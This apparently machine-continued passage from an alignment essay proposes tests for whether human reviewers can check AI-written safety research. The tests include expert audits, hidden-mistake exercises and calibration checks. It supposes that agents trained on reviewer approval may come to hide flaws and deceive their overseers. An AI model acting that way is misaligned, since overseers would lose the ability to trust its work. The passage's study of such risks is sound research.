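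Random audits could provide evidence on the dispute about checking. Researchers might randomly select 50 pieces of AI-written safety research that reviewers had approved after ten hours each, and pay experts to spend 1,000 hours on each one. Frequent serious flaws would support Wentworth's view, and rare ones would support Christiano's. Wentworth considers his view very testable but says the tests are expensive, and this one would take 50,000 hours. Christiano's own test is to look for vulnerabilities that are slow to confirm even after someone has explained them. It is cheaper and would produce examples that anyone could examine.

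Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide mistakes in a collection of research while another tries to find them with help from AI agents. Their argument would be stronger if reviewers found fewer of the mistakes the longer the agents had trained on reviewers' approval. Agents could also estimate the chances of correlated events that have already happened but aren't in their training data. If events they rate 95 percent likely happened only 70 percent of the time, their safety assessments would deserve little trust.

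The reviewer's trade-off can be tested by measuring how much extra time systems need with each new method of getting at a model's knowledge. Suppose systems that act only on what overseers can confirm take 50 percent longer on the same work, and later methods reduce the extra time to 20 and then 5 percent without opening new ways to cheat. The reviewer would then be wrong in practice, even if some trade-off remained in principle. If the extra time stayed near 50 percent across several quite different methods, that would suggest a limit on how far it can be reduced.

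The ten-year question is the hardest to get evidence about. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 2015, have it judge which plans of that time would leave their makers in control of what they had started, and compare its answers with what had happened by 2025. Failure on this test would be strong evidence against relying on this kind of transfer, but success would be weaker evidence for it, because few if any plans of that decade involved AI systems able to interfere with the outcome.
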